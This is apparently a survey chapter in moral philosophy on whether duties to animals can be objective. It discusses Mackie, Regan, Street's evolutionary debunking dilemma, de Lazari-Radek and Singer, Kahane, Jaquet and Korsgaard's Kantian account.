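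Mackie is usually read as concluding that there are no moral obligations at all. On this reading, the word "obligation" can only refer to something objectively prescriptive, meaning a fact that by itself determines what people should do. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* sets out this reading and, as its title suggests, challenges it. If Mackie rejected only objective obligations, people could still have some other kind of duty to animals. Mackie's view threatens Regan's theory on either reading, because Regan claimed that inherent value was objective.

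R. M. Hare thought this dispute was empty. He imagined two worlds in which people care about the same things and act in the same ways, although only one contains objective values, and he couldn't see what the difference amounted to. Mackie replied in *Ethics* (1990; first published 1977) that something "backs up and validates" some of people's concern only in the world with objective values. If people in both worlds looked after their hens equally well, only those in that world would be right to think that the hens' value required it.

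Realists have several replies. Rawlette thinks badness is a felt quality of pain, which would mean that everyone has experienced it. If moral truths resemble mathematical truths, as Singer came to think, nobody should expect to find them with an instrument. In *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, Wiggins (2005) holds that Mackie showed only that philosophers should study the resources of ethical thinking more closely.

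Strangeness alone is weak evidence that something doesn't exist, since physics contains many strange things. But physicists accept those things because they explain observations, so the realist needs to show that objective value explains something too. Mackie's argument also gives no reason to treat animals worse than people, because if it works, people have no objective value either.

### What inherent value explains

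Rowlands agrees with Regan that animals have rights, but he calls inherent value mysterious. He asks whether it is a basic feature of the universe, like electric charge, or arises from more basic features. Physicists seem unlikely to find it among the basic features, and if it arises from them, Regan should explain how. Rowlands compares him with philosophers who argue that no brain could reason, so people must have a non-physical mind, but never explain how a non-physical mind could reason. He thinks Regan and these philosophers have only named what they can't explain.

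Scientists do sometimes infer that a thing exists before they know much about it. Astronomers found Neptune by inferring that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. They later proposed another large planet beyond Neptune for similar reasons, but a better figure for Neptune's mass made it unnecessary. Astronomers could test both ideas with further observations. Regan can test his only against other moral beliefs, so it is harder to tell whether inherent value is real or an unnecessary assumption.

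Rowlands also calls inherent value ad hoc. A utilitarian could escape the example of the games by declaring that no amount of pleasure for the spectators could make up for the captives' misery, because the two can't be compared. But this would convince nobody if he said it only when his theory gave an embarrassing answer. Rowlands thinks Regan likewise introduces inherent value only where he needs it to match his moral beliefs.

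The charge that Regan's theory is ad hoc seems too harsh. His criterion applies to every subject-of-a-life, even when this is inconvenient. It led him to condemn all animal farming, a practice most of his readers accepted. It also supported a principle that, as Rowlands points out, favours saving one person's life over saving the legs of a million others. A theorist who was only trying to fix problems in the theory would have avoided both results, though they may still count against it.

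Realists could make either objection. Someone may be certain that suffering is objectively bad and still think that the value of the cup explains nothing. Rowlands has also become less sure of his criticism, writing in the second edition of his book that Regan's theory no longer seems as "metaphysically outrageous" to him as it once did.

### Whether "it has value" adds anything to "it can suffer"

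Regan's defenders could remove the mystery about a pig's value by saying that it consists in there being reasons to treat the pig well. Scanlon defended a general account of value along these lines. But if the pig's value consists in those reasons, it can't also explain them. We could leave out the value and say that the pig can suffer and wants to go on living, and that these are reasons not to hurt or kill it.

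Benjamin Sachs makes a similar objection to talk of moral status. In *The Status of Moral Status* (2011), he considers whether a being's moral status is a further fact about it, whether it isn't, and whether people who mention it are expressing an attitude. He argues that in each case other words would be clearer. In *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned* (2017), Oscar Horta observes that people have typically used the concept to rank adult humans above everyone else. Explaining status through value doesn't obviously help. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told the Prindle Institute (2025) that by moral standing he meant "a certain kind of intrinsic value". This is a reasonable definition, but a definition can't show why a hen has moral standing or intrinsic value.

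*Moral status* offers two replies to Sachs. The term "moral status" is convenient because it replaces a longer statement about interests and obligations, and it captures the general idea that a being matters apart from its usefulness to others. These are both good reasons to keep it, but if the term is shorthand for the claim that we have duties based on the hen's interests, it can't also be the reason we have those duties.

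Regan's better reply is that "it can suffer" leaves out part of what he meant. A utilitarian agrees that the captives in the arena suffer. Regan also claimed that no total benefit could justify sacrificing them, and the capacity to suffer doesn't entail that. A critic can answer that we could state this limit directly, without mentioning value. Regan would then have to show that inherent value explains the limit, which Rowlands doubts.

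Utilitarians can defend themselves against the image of the cup, too. The philosopher Richard Chappell's blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes what has final value from those for whose sake people have reason to act. A hen's pleasure may be good as an end, but a farmer who provides a dust bath does it for the hen, not for the pleasure. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, argues that everything good must be good *for* someone. If that is right, nothing in the cup would have value unless it mattered to the hen, and we can say this without giving the hen a separate value of its own. A utilitarian who agrees can also accept that a painlessly killed hen has lost something that its replacement's happiness does not give back to it, but may still think the exchange permissible because the replacement gains as much as the first hen loses.

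### Whether value needs a valuer

The American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott thinks nothing could have value in Moore's sense. Coventry and Hiller, in *Hume on Animals and the Rest of Nature*, quote his claim that "there can be no value apart from an evaluator". In his view, people project their feelings onto the world, and if all human consciousness vanished, nothing would be good or bad. He adds that although people create value, it need not be about them. They can value a wolf for its own sake, not only for what it does for them.

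Callicott's conclusion goes further than his premise, because even if value needs a valuer, the valuer need not be human. If people disappeared tomorrow, the surviving hens would still seek out food and avoid pain. Callicott could reply that wanting food is not the same as judging it valuable. But value may only need someone for whom things can go well or badly, not someone who judges. Penicillin was valuable before anyone judged it to be, because there were sick people it could have helped. A hen could likewise make it true that shade is good for hens, although no hen has ever made a value judgment. In *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, Green (1996) uses Korsgaard's distinctions to argue that things in nature can have value that is objective but extrinsic, as the shade does.

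People who care about hens can hope now that the last hens on Earth won't starve in locked cages after everyone has gone. If we count as valuable whatever people *as they are today* value for its own nature, then those hens have value even though nobody is left to care about them. Their value would be subjective, because it comes from present attitudes, but it would not vary with who was around to admire them. This is one way to make sense of Langton's surprising claim, against Moore, that intrinsic value can be merely subjective.

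But present attitudes differ and can change, which is why Garner objects to basing protection on them. Callicott thinks people who understand the facts will tend to agree, partly because they share an evolutionary history. His example is the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who turned against wolf hunting after seeing deer strip the mountains of vegetation once the wolves had gone. Coventry and Hiller suggest that this may be too optimistic, and the farmer already knows exactly what his cage does to the hen. Callicott was also concerned mainly with ecosystems, a view that would do little for a caged hen. His early work opposed an ethics centred on individual animals because healthy ecosystems depend on predators killing prey.

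Rowlands tries to keep Regan's conclusions without relying on either objective value or what people happen to care about. Many people felt that the theft of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* was a disaster even if they didn't like the picture, so people can value things for their own sake. He argues that principles people already accept, such as equal consideration, commit them to valuing animals in this way, even if they don't currently do so. His argument therefore applies even if the public doesn't care about hens, but it doesn't apply to someone who gives up those principles.

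A realist cannot use Callicott's argument or Mackie's. A realist who thinks that suffering is bad regardless of anyone's attitude toward it already denies that value depends on an evaluator, but can still accept that nothing would be good or bad in a universe where nothing could feel.

### Johnston's conscious valuers

The philosopher Mark Johnston argues that animals have objective worth and tries to say what it consists in. In *The Objective Prescriptive Core of Morality* (2025), he says that moral demands are objectively prescriptive, in Mackie's phrase, if they give people weighty reasons that don't come from people's own responses.

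Johnston agrees with Kant that a being has moral status because it has objective worth, and that people wrong it if they fail to respect its real and legitimate interests. But Kant thought this worth lay in the ability to direct one's actions by reason, which many animals with moral status lack. Johnston also disagrees with Bentham about the capacity to suffer. Johnston regards it as an infirmity, which can't by itself give a being worth. At most, it is a reliable sign of whatever does give it worth.

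In Johnston's view, worth lies in being a conscious valuer that can act to secure what it values. A hen's evolved feelings present a dust bath as good, and the hen can go and take one. What is valuable varies between species, and a dust bath would do little for a pig. Johnston adds that valuing what is valuable is itself a higher kind of value, which every conscious will has. He thinks there is only one kind of moral status and that it has no degrees, so this worth gives a hen the same status as a human being. Human beings matter in a distinctive way because their interests are wider and more important. Someone who could save only a child or a hen from a burning barn could therefore save the child because the child has more to lose, without treating the hen as a lower class of being.

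Johnston's criterion fits hens more easily than Regan's does, because Johnston's doesn't include a sense of the future. It also supports an objection to cages that doesn't depend on pain. If a drug stopped a hen from suffering in its cage, the cage would still keep it from things it valued. Chalmers's criterion is wider still, because it doesn't require the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that Johnston's valuers need to show them what is good.

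Johnston's argument against Bentham is less convincing. Bentham didn't claim that suffering makes a being admirable. A being that can suffer has something to lose, and that may be enough to explain why people can wrong it. Johnston's criterion seems to leave out an animal that feels pain but has never been able to do anything about it, although hurting such an animal for fun would surely wrong it. He might answer that its pain already involves a frustrated will, but then suffering seems to be more than a sign of worth.

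Johnston partly answers Rowlands by saying which features of an animal give it worth. But his explanation assumes that what the hen values is really valuable. If a dust bath is good only because the hen wants it, then valuing what is valuable amounts to having desires, and it isn't clear why that gives a being worth. If the dust bath is good for some other reason, Mackie can ask about that value instead.

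Johnston bases his case for objectivity on how shamefully late people have been to appreciate animals' interests. One way to spell out the argument is as follows. If people's responses created the protections that animals are owed, then hens would have been owed no protection before anybody responded to their interests, and the people who ignored them would have overlooked nothing. Yet many people now think that they and their ancestors were shamefully slow to see something. Since people can only be late in recognising what was already there, the protections must have existed before the responses did.

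Shame also seems to require that people *could* have known better. This helps answer Mackie's worry that we would need a special faculty to perceive objective values, since people could notice that a hen was struggling to get out without one.

The argument is most difficult for views that base duties on actual agreement, because they may imply that a society is mistaken to feel ashamed of its old cages. Other views can explain the shame more easily. A contractualist can say that earlier generations failed to work out what a fair agreement required. An expressivist can say that people who feel ashamed are applying their present attitudes to the past. Even Harman could say that Americans who accepted a rule against needless suffering were slow to apply it to hens.

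Some of what people learned late was also about hens' minds rather than morality. Every side can accept that hens have interests. Johnston needs the further claim, which his opponents dispute, that those interests gave people reasons all along, whatever anybody thought of them.

### What each view can mean by "for its own sake"

Most of these views allow people to say that a hen matters for its own sake, because the phrase can mean simply that the hen's interests count whether or not they benefit anyone else. That meaning leaves open where the hen's importance comes from.

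A realist can hold that a hen's condition gives people reasons that apply regardless of what they think, without accepting Regan's theory of inherent value.

A conventionalist who says that hens have intrinsic value can mean that his society has a rule requiring farmers to consider hens' interests directly, with no mention of human benefit. Contractarians can mean that bargainers adopted such a rule because enough of them cared about hens, and contractualists can mean that a hen's trustee could insist on one. Constructivists such as Korsgaard say instead that anyone who values things is committed to treating the hen's good as an end.

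An expressivist who says that a hen matters for its own sake is expressing a concern for the hen that doesn't depend on its usefulness. He can even call this concern correct, but he is then endorsing the concern rather than reporting a fact that supports it.

Error theorists have to deny that the hen matters for its own sake if that means it has objective value. They can still care about it for its own sake, as the child cares about the teddy bear. An error theorist who kept hens might buy them a larger cage only to make them more comfortable.

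## Does evolution undermine belief in objective duties to animals?

Natural selection shaped the brains people use to judge whether a hen's suffering matters. Selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants, whether or not those traits help them recognise moral truths. An evolutionary debunking argument uses this history to challenge a moral belief. It can take away our justification for holding the belief, but it can't show that the belief is false, as Kahane explains in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). If you learned that you thought hens deserved more room only because a hypnotist had given you the idea, you would need a new reason to think so, even though it might still be true.

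### Street's dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this kind of argument against realism as a whole. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If there are stance-independent truths about value, then either selection had no relation to those truths or it tracked them.
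3. If it had no relation to them, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it tracked them, our ancestors left more descendants because they grasped truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a rival hypothesis explains the evidence better.
5. So realists must accept either widespread scepticism or poor science.
6. Neither is acceptable, so we should give up realism.

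To support the opening premise, Street points out that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to return favours and to do more for their own children than for strangers. These are the beliefs we would expect if selection had shaped them. She thinks selection worked on unreflective tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, and that these tendencies later influenced people's moral judgments without determining them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called on to kill other men's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, but her argument depends only on their outline being correct.

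Street compares a realist who sees no relation between selection and moral truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One might object that people can correct their beliefs by reasoning, but Street replies that we can assess one belief about value only by relying on others. If selection has distorted all of them, the beliefs we use to make corrections are distorted too.

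The other option is that selection favoured people who could see what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested to Street that humans were selected for responding to reasons, as giraffes were for their long necks. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who believed they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more offspring, whether or not the belief was true. It is also hard to see how grasping a non-natural moral truth could have helped anyone to survive, in the way that noticing a fire helps a creature avoid being burned.

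Street's examples include the belief that killing a human being is much more serious than killing an animal. A realist who thinks selection tracked the truth has to say that people believe this because it is true. Street can say that ancestors who felt this way did better than those who didn't. Her account also explains why people so readily favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency that many now think has no moral justification. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking are flawed, but acknowledges that most people find the idea implausible.

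### Whose attitude makes pain bad

Realists often treat pain as the clearest case of something objectively bad. Street addresses the claim that is hardest to deny, that a creature's pain gives *that creature* a reason to stop it, by asking what realists mean by "pain".

Realists who call pain objectively bad might mean by "pain" a kind of sensation that a creature need not dislike. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg whose drugs make him enjoy the sensation. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to. A realist who thinks it does must also explain why nearly all creatures happen to dislike a sensation that is objectively bad. Natural selection explains the dislike without assuming that the sensation is bad, since animals that enjoyed the feeling of a breaking bone would have left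 few descendants.

Alternatively, realists might count a sensation as pain only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively inclined to avoid or stop it. Street thinks this definition is more plausible, and it allows that many animals feel pain. But then the badness of pain depends partly on an attitude, which she thinks realists deny.

A realist about duties to animals can accept that a hen's pain is bad because the hen dislikes it, since that attitude belongs to the hen and not to the people judging how farmers treat it. Street defines realism more strictly than Schwenkenbecher and Rubin do, ruling out dependence on anyone's evaluative attitudes, including an animal's unreflective ones. So her argument about pain doesn't show that a hen's pain would stop being bad if farmers approved of it. However, realists still have to explain how people could know that the hen's dislike gives *them*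 a reason to act.

### A belief that costs its owner descendants

In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept that natural selection discredits many moral beliefs, such as the belief that incest between consenting adult siblings is wrong. But they think there is one belief it does not discredit, Sidgwick's principle that each individual's good matters as much as any other's, which they call universal benevolence.

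Biologists can explain more limited kinds of altruism. When asked whether he would lay down his life for his brother, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. Full siblings share half their genes on average and first cousins an eighth, so either group would carry, on average, as many copies of his genes as he would lose by dying. People may also gain by helping those who will help them in return, or by supporting their own group. None of this explains concern for a hen, which is unrelated to us, returns no favours and can be eaten. An ancestor who gave hens' interests equal weight during a famine would probably have left fewer children than one who ate the hens.

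De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that people discovered universal benevolence by reasoning. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve practical problems, but the same ability may also lead to conclusions that do nothing for survival. They trust a moral intuition more if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if neither evolution nor any other process unconnected with truth explains it. They think universal benevolence passes all three tests. Favouring oneself or one's relatives fails the third. Favouring one's own species seems to fail it too, if Street is right about why people take killing humans more seriously.

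De Lazari-Radek and Singer need universal benevolence to be self-evident in its own right. They don't argue that people should extend their concern from relatives to everyone because the boundary is arbitrary. Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, repeats a joke of Kahane's that shows why this would be a poor argument. Someone meets a madman counting the blades of grass in his own garden and tells him that the boundary is arbitrary, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. If selection gave people a groundless concern for their families, a wider version of that concern might be just as groundless.

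Street had already considered the idea that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability. She thinks that a faculty able to detect independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, like the eye, and nobody believes that the eye arose as an accidental by-product. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that moral knowledge requires only ordinary reasoning, not a special faculty. But mathematical reasoning extends an ability to count, which helped our ancestors because they counted correctly. Their moral judgments do not seem to have helped them because those judgments were correct.

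This is close to Aubé Beaudoin's main criticism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say they accept a relation between selection and moral truth, but he argues that they deny it, because on their account reason evolved without tracking moral truths. It would then be remarkable luck that reason reveals them. He sees a further coincidence in the fact that selection gave people attitudes about altruism, fairness and punishment. These are also central topics of morality, yet on this view the attitudes do nothing to make any moral claim true.

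The overlap in subject matter seems less mysterious than Aubé Beaudoin suggests. Morality is largely about how creatures with interests treat each other, and social animals would need attitudes about that whatever the moral truth was. His point about luck is harder to answer. Appealing to self-evidence doesn't help much, because people can find a principle self-evident for reasons unrelated to its truth. He also points out that some beliefs without an evolutionary origin are terrible. Selection probably doesn't explain why people once thought witches should burn, but this doesn't count in the belief's favour.

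Concern for animals may have an evolutionary explanation. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau listed concern for small animals among the beliefs that selection seems unable to explain. Aubé Beaudoin replies that people dote on kittens and seal pups but not on cockroaches and spiders. Finding babies cute encourages parents to look after them, and the feeling can easily spread to the young of other species. This may explain why people find chicks endearing, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think an adult hen has an equal claim to consideration.

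Other critics question the contrast between benevolence and self-interest. Crisp objected that selection would favour concern for relatives, not pure egoism, so it explains egoism no better than it explains universal benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, grant that selection would not produce egoism, but answer that looking after oneself usually helps a person to reproduce, while sacrificing one's interests for strangers usually doesn't. They now call their argument "persuasive but not decisive". Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is also open to debunking. By 2025, Crisp seems to have moved towards Singer and de Lazari-Radek's view, describing egoism as the more vulnerable position, partly because of doubts about personal identity.

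### Equal concern with nothing to be concerned about

Even if universal benevolence survives the evolutionary challenge, Kahane argues that it is empty by itself, because someone could accept that everyone's good counts equally without knowing what is good for anyone. A farmer who accepted it would know that a hen's good mattered as much as his own, but he would still need to know that suffering is bad for the hen. Kahane thinks the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest beliefs about value to explain by natural selection.

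So if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. The theories of well-being most likely to survive this argument are those that never helped anyone reproduce, such as the view that the best life is spent in ascetic contemplation of deep truths. A hen can't contemplate deep truths, so on that view it would apparently have no well-being for the farmer to consider.

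De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed the problem in 2012. They replied that if selection could explain every theory of well-being, this would give us no reason to prefer one to another, so the debate between the theories would be unchanged. Kahane compares them with members of a cult who discover that they admire their leader only because of brainwashing, and who therefore shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

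They also cannot postpone the question of well-being, because a tendency to favour oneself is useless to a creature with no idea of what is good for it. If selection gave people this tendency, it must also have given them some beliefs about pain and pleasure.

Kahane then considers ways to rescue those beliefs. People might confirm independently, by reasoning, that pain is bad, but a defender of partiality can say the same of his own view. The philosopher Knut Skarsaune instead assumes that pain is bad. If it is, natural selection led people to a true belief, even though it favoured the belief for reasons other than its truth. This argument seems circular, but so does any argument that eyesight is reliable, since it must rely on eyesight somewhere. Kahane leaves open whether Skarsaune's assumption is legitimate. If it is, parents may also assume that they owe more to their own children, and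 the argument against partiality fails.

That leaves two options, which Kahane calls packages. Realists can keep universal benevolence but lose the badness of suffering. Antirealists can keep the badness of suffering but will find universal benevolence hard to defend, because human attitudes are mostly partial. Kahane thinks many people would find the antirealist package far more attractive. He adds that Singer once told him he would lean towards antirealism if he couldn't answer the evolutionary argument against realism. Neither package strongly supports a duty to the hen, because under realism nobody would know that its suffering was bad, and without realism its suffering might count only as much as people cared about it.

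### Attempts to save the badness of suffering

Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, quotes de Lazari-Radek and Singer's answer from their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*. They say that the way pain feels is enough to make creatures avoid it, so *believing* that it is bad would have brought no extra advantage. A belief that incest is wrong, by contrast, helps to restrain people who are tempted by it. Jaquet objects that the two cases look alike, because most people are disgusted by incest without needing a moral belief, and some people, such as masochists, seek out pain. Jaquet adds that even if selection didn't directly favour the belief that pain is bad, it may have favoured a dislike of pain that then produced the belief, which would be enough to debunk it.

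Singer and de Lazari-Radek did not address Kahane's objection in their 2016 reply to critics, but a concession they made there shows why the objection matters. Mariko Nakano-Okuno had argued that Sidgwick's principles don't by themselves require concern for all sentient beings. They agreed that universal benevolence covers members of other species only if they are "capable of having a good at all". It would not cover hens if only the autonomous actions of moral agents had value. Singer and de Lazari-Radek include hens because they also believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and Kahane says they have undermined that belief.

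They reject Nakano-Okuno's suggestion that we might leave out animals whose feelings we can't imagine. They say that if a creature feels pleasure or pain, its experiences matter, and that whether it feels them is a question for science. They cite a 2012 declaration in which a group of neuroscientists concluded that birds have the neurological basis for consciousness.

Bramble (2017) offers a more direct defence in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. Street and Kahane assume that injury hurts and infer that creatures who hated the feeling survived. Bramble suggests instead that the earliest creatures capable of pain may already have hated it, before injury caused it. A mutation could then have made injury painful for some of them, who avoided injury better than their rivals. Selection would then explain why injury hurts but not why creatures hate pain. A realist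 could say that they hate it because it is bad, and that even simple animals can tell that it is. Bramble quotes the philosopher Irwin Goldstein's remark that "creatures of elementary intelligence are still capable of elementary insights".

Bramble admits that our hatred of pain and pain's link with injury may have evolved together. A single hated feeling that accompanies many kinds of injury would be more efficient than a separate aversion to each, and this explanation would debunk the belief that pain is bad. He doubts that they evolved together, because any feeling could then have played pain's role, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. We want many things not to happen without finding them awful in the way pain is. But a creature that found burns unbearable would avoid fire more reliably than one that mildly preferred not to be burned, so selection could explain the awfulness too.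 Bramble also doesn't explain how the badness of pain made simple creatures hate it, so his account is open to Street's complaint about obscurity.

Rawlette and Sinhababu might say that we need no evolutionary explanation, because we can feel that pain is bad. Kahane replies that we may learn from introspection what pain is like, but that selection could still explain why we believe it is bad.

Jaquet's own solution is to be a realist about morality but not about well-being. On his view, pain is bad for a hen because the hen dislikes it. If selection had made hens like the sensation, it would have been good for them, so there is no independent truth about its value that evolved attitudes could fail to match. But it is still objectively true that everyone's well-being counts equally, and people grasp this by reason. He denies that he separates morality from well-being merely to escape Kahane's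 objection. He argues that we would need to know something about Charles Manson's desires to tell whether a life of serial killing was good for him, but not to tell that it was wrong.

A critic can object that the claim "what is good for a creature is what it wants" itself looks like an objective truth about well-being. Jaquet answers that people probably reached this belief through reasoning, not natural selection, though he admits this is speculative. His proposal fits the case of the hen, because it makes the badness of her pain depend on her attitudes and not on the farmer's. But it works only if people discovered universal benevolence through reason, so it doesn't answer Aubé Beaudoin.

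### The belief that humans matter more

Some defenders of animals use debunking arguments against only one moral belief, that human interests matter much more than similar interests of other animals. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet argues that this belief comes largely from tribalism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. He thinks this is a reason to distrust the belief, because tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and so would produce true beliefs only by accident. He adds that tribalism also produces many false beliefs, including racist ones.

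The point about accident seems to depend on moral realism, but the point about racism doesn't. If moral truth depends on what people value, their attachment to their own kind may help determine what is true, and there is no independent truth that tribalism could have caused them to miss. Street allows that someone who thinks less of outsiders can be mistaken even if there are no independent moral truths, because the attitude may conflict with his other values. A constructivist or an expressivist who rejects racism therefore has a reason to be suspicious of any belief with the same source.

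Like Singer's appeal to consistency, this version works only on people who already reject racism. Many of them can't name a relevant difference between species and race but still feel sure that humans matter more, and Jaquet adds a reason to trust that feeling less. They might reply that loyalty to friends and family also involves favouring one's own, and few people think all such loyalty is a mistake. The argument therefore depends on whether preferring humans is more like racism or more like loving one's family, and the evolutionary origin of the preference doesn't settle that.

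In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet offers another explanation, unrelated to evolution, of why people think animals matter less than humans. Most people who eat meat think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, but they routinely act in ways that cause such harm. They can ease the discomfort of this conflict by deciding that animals matter much less. Both realists and antirealists can distrust a belief adopted because it is convenient. However, the explanation doesn't obviously apply to vegetarians who think that humans matter more.

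Defenders of animals rely on intuitions too, and *The Speciesism Debate* recommends testing both sides' intuitions in this way. Some people also reject equality between humans and animals for reasons that don't come from tribal feeling. Carruthers, for example, appeals to a theory of what morality is for, so an opponent would have to answer that theory. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* argues that people can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced. Jaquet thinks little evidence for speciesism remains once people set aside the intuition behind it.

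Debunking the belief that people matter more than animals will change how people treat animals only if that belief influences their behavior. A farmer may cage hens because cages are cheap, without having any view about whether people matter more than hens. Some philosophers, including Travis Timmerman, have questioned whether speciesism explains people's conduct. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) defends the usual view that speciesism is widespread, and notes that nearly everyone routinely treats animals in ways they would never treat other people. Low cost alone doesn't explain this difference, since caging people could be cheap too.

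The table compares what each philosopher's assumptions imply for beliefs about animals.

| Assumptions | Beliefs that survive |
|---|---|
| Street, if realism is true | Hardly any belief about value, except by luck |
| Street, if value depends on attitudes | That pain is bad for the creature that has it; concern for hens survives if it holds up against a person's other values |
| De Lazari-Radek and Singer | That everyone's good counts equally and that suffering is bad; favouring oneself or one's relatives does not survive |
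| Kahane, if realism is true and debunking works | Perhaps that everyone's good counts equally, but not that suffering is bad |
| Kahane, if strong convictions can resist debunking | That suffering is bad, but also that people may favour their own |
| Bramble | That pain is bad, because creatures hated it before selection linked it to injury |
| Jaquet, on well-being | That everyone's good counts equally, as an objective truth, and that pain is bad for a hen because she dislikes it |
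| Jaquet, on tribalism | Moral beliefs with a more reliable source; the intuition that humans matter more does not survive |
| Aubé Beaudoin | If realism is true and selection had no relation to moral truth, none without unexplained luck; without realism, those that people endorse on reflection |

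## Do duties to animals follow from the act of valuing?

Street's evolutionary argument threatens only moral truths that would hold whatever anybody valued, so constructivists can accept it. Some of them argue that anyone who values anything is already committed to duties to animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivism is appealing because it promises truths that don't depend on what people actually judge but still have authority over them. Korsgaard's attempt to derive duties to animals this way is the best known. She built it from Kant's ethics, although Kant himself denied that we have duties to animals.

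### Kant's duties to oneself

Kant asked for better treatment of animals than his reputation suggests. Korsgaard (2004) gathers his remarks in the lecture *Fellow Creatures*. He thought people may kill animals, but only quickly and painlessly, and never for sport. They may make animals work, but not so hard that it strains them, and should be grateful for the work. He opposed painful experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could reach their goal without them. He told his students that Leibniz, after studying a worm, carefully put it back on its leaf.

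But in Kant's view people owe all this to themselves, as part of a duty to keep their sympathy alive. A man who lets his old horse starve breaches that duty even if he never hurts anybody as a result. Kant thought people mistake this duty to themselves for a duty to the horse.

In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) calls the explanation incoherent. She argues that a horse can be a victim of cruelty only if it resembles human beings in the relevant ways, and that whatever makes cruelty to a human being wrong then also makes cruelty to the horse wrong.

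Kant looked for an indirect explanation because he thought one being could have a duty to another only if the second being's will could bind the first. On his account, moral laws are laws that rational beings make for themselves and each other, and a horse can't take part in making them. Korsgaard points out that Kant starts from horses' inability to place anyone under an obligation, rather than from the idea that they are worth little, and concludes that they lack the special worth of an "end in itself", a being that nobody may treat as a mere means.

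She accepts that only rational beings make moral laws but denies that the laws protect only those who make them. Suppose that only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman who had no part in making that law can still invoke it against a man who tries to silence her. In the same way, moral laws could protect a pig even though it cannot make them.

Kant's test for moral laws doesn't help much to establish duties to animals. He asked whether, if everybody acted in a certain way, a person could still achieve his aim by doing so. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because nobody would lend if everyone in need of money lied. Eating pigs for pleasure passes, since it works equally well however many people do it. Korsgaard regards this as a defect in the test, because similar acts against people could pass it too. She looks instead at what people do when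 they choose.

### From a person's good to a pig's

Korsgaard's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything good is good *for* someone, and everything important is important *to* someone.
2. Animals have a good of their own, which they experience and pursue.
3. When a person chooses to pursue something, she treats what is good for her as good absolutely, meaning that it gives everyone a reason.
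4. She treats it this way because she is a creature that has a good, and not only because she is rational.
5. So she must, to be consistent, treat the good of every such creature as good absolutely. Every such creature is an end in itself.

Korsgaard expresses the idea in the opening premise by calling value "tethered". This idea rules out intrinsic value in Moore's sense, but it doesn't make all value relative, because something could still be absolutely good if it were worth pursuing from everyone's point of view.

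Korsgaard takes her account of an animal's good from Aristotle. Rust is bad for a car, but only because people want to drive it. Drought is bad for a plant in a deeper sense, because a plant's function is to keep itself going. A pig also keeps itself going, but it does so partly by finding hunger unpleasant and looking for food. In Korsgaard's phrase, an animal "matters to itself". Even a sow that puts her piglets first matters to herself in this sense, since she pursues their safety. Korsgaard admits she is tempted to think that people might owe something to plants and even to tools, though she doesn't insist on it.

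The step from wanting something to treating it as absolutely good needs the most explanation. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, uses the example of going out for a cup of coffee. The drinker treats the coffee as a reason to leave the house, and also as a reason for other people not to block his way needlessly. Yet he doesn't think coffee has a value of its own that everybody must respect. He can say only that it matters to him. So when he pursues it as worthwhile, Korsgaard argues, he assumes that what matters to him really matters, "because I matter".

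Kant would agree so far, but he thought that people have this standing because they choose rationally. Korsgaard replies that before people have made a choice that could be respected, they already treat some options as worth choosing, usually because those options would feed them, relieve their pain or help people they love. At that stage they value their condition as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and a pig is in that condition too.

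Korsgaard concludes that "end in itself" has an active sense, a being whose choices make laws for itself and others, and a passive sense, a being whose good everyone must treat as worth pursuing. An adult human being is an end in itself in both senses, and a pig only in the passive one. A pig therefore has no duties, and people don't owe its decisions the respect they owe each other's, but they do have to take its good into account. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, finds both senses in a single act of choice. The choice involves the passive sense because a person aims at what is good for her or for those she loves, and the active sense because, once she has chosen, she and others are bound by her choice. Someone who decides to write a book, for example, has made a law for her future self, who will have to work on days when she would rather not.

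### More important to whom?

Many people who accept that pigs suffer still think that people are more important. Korsgaard asks to whom they are more important. A review of her book *Fellow Creatures*, which has the same title, explains that on her view coffee matters because it matters to people, and acorns matter because they matter to squirrels. In the same way, she holds that people matter to people and squirrels to squirrels, and that there is no further standpoint from which to decide which matters more.

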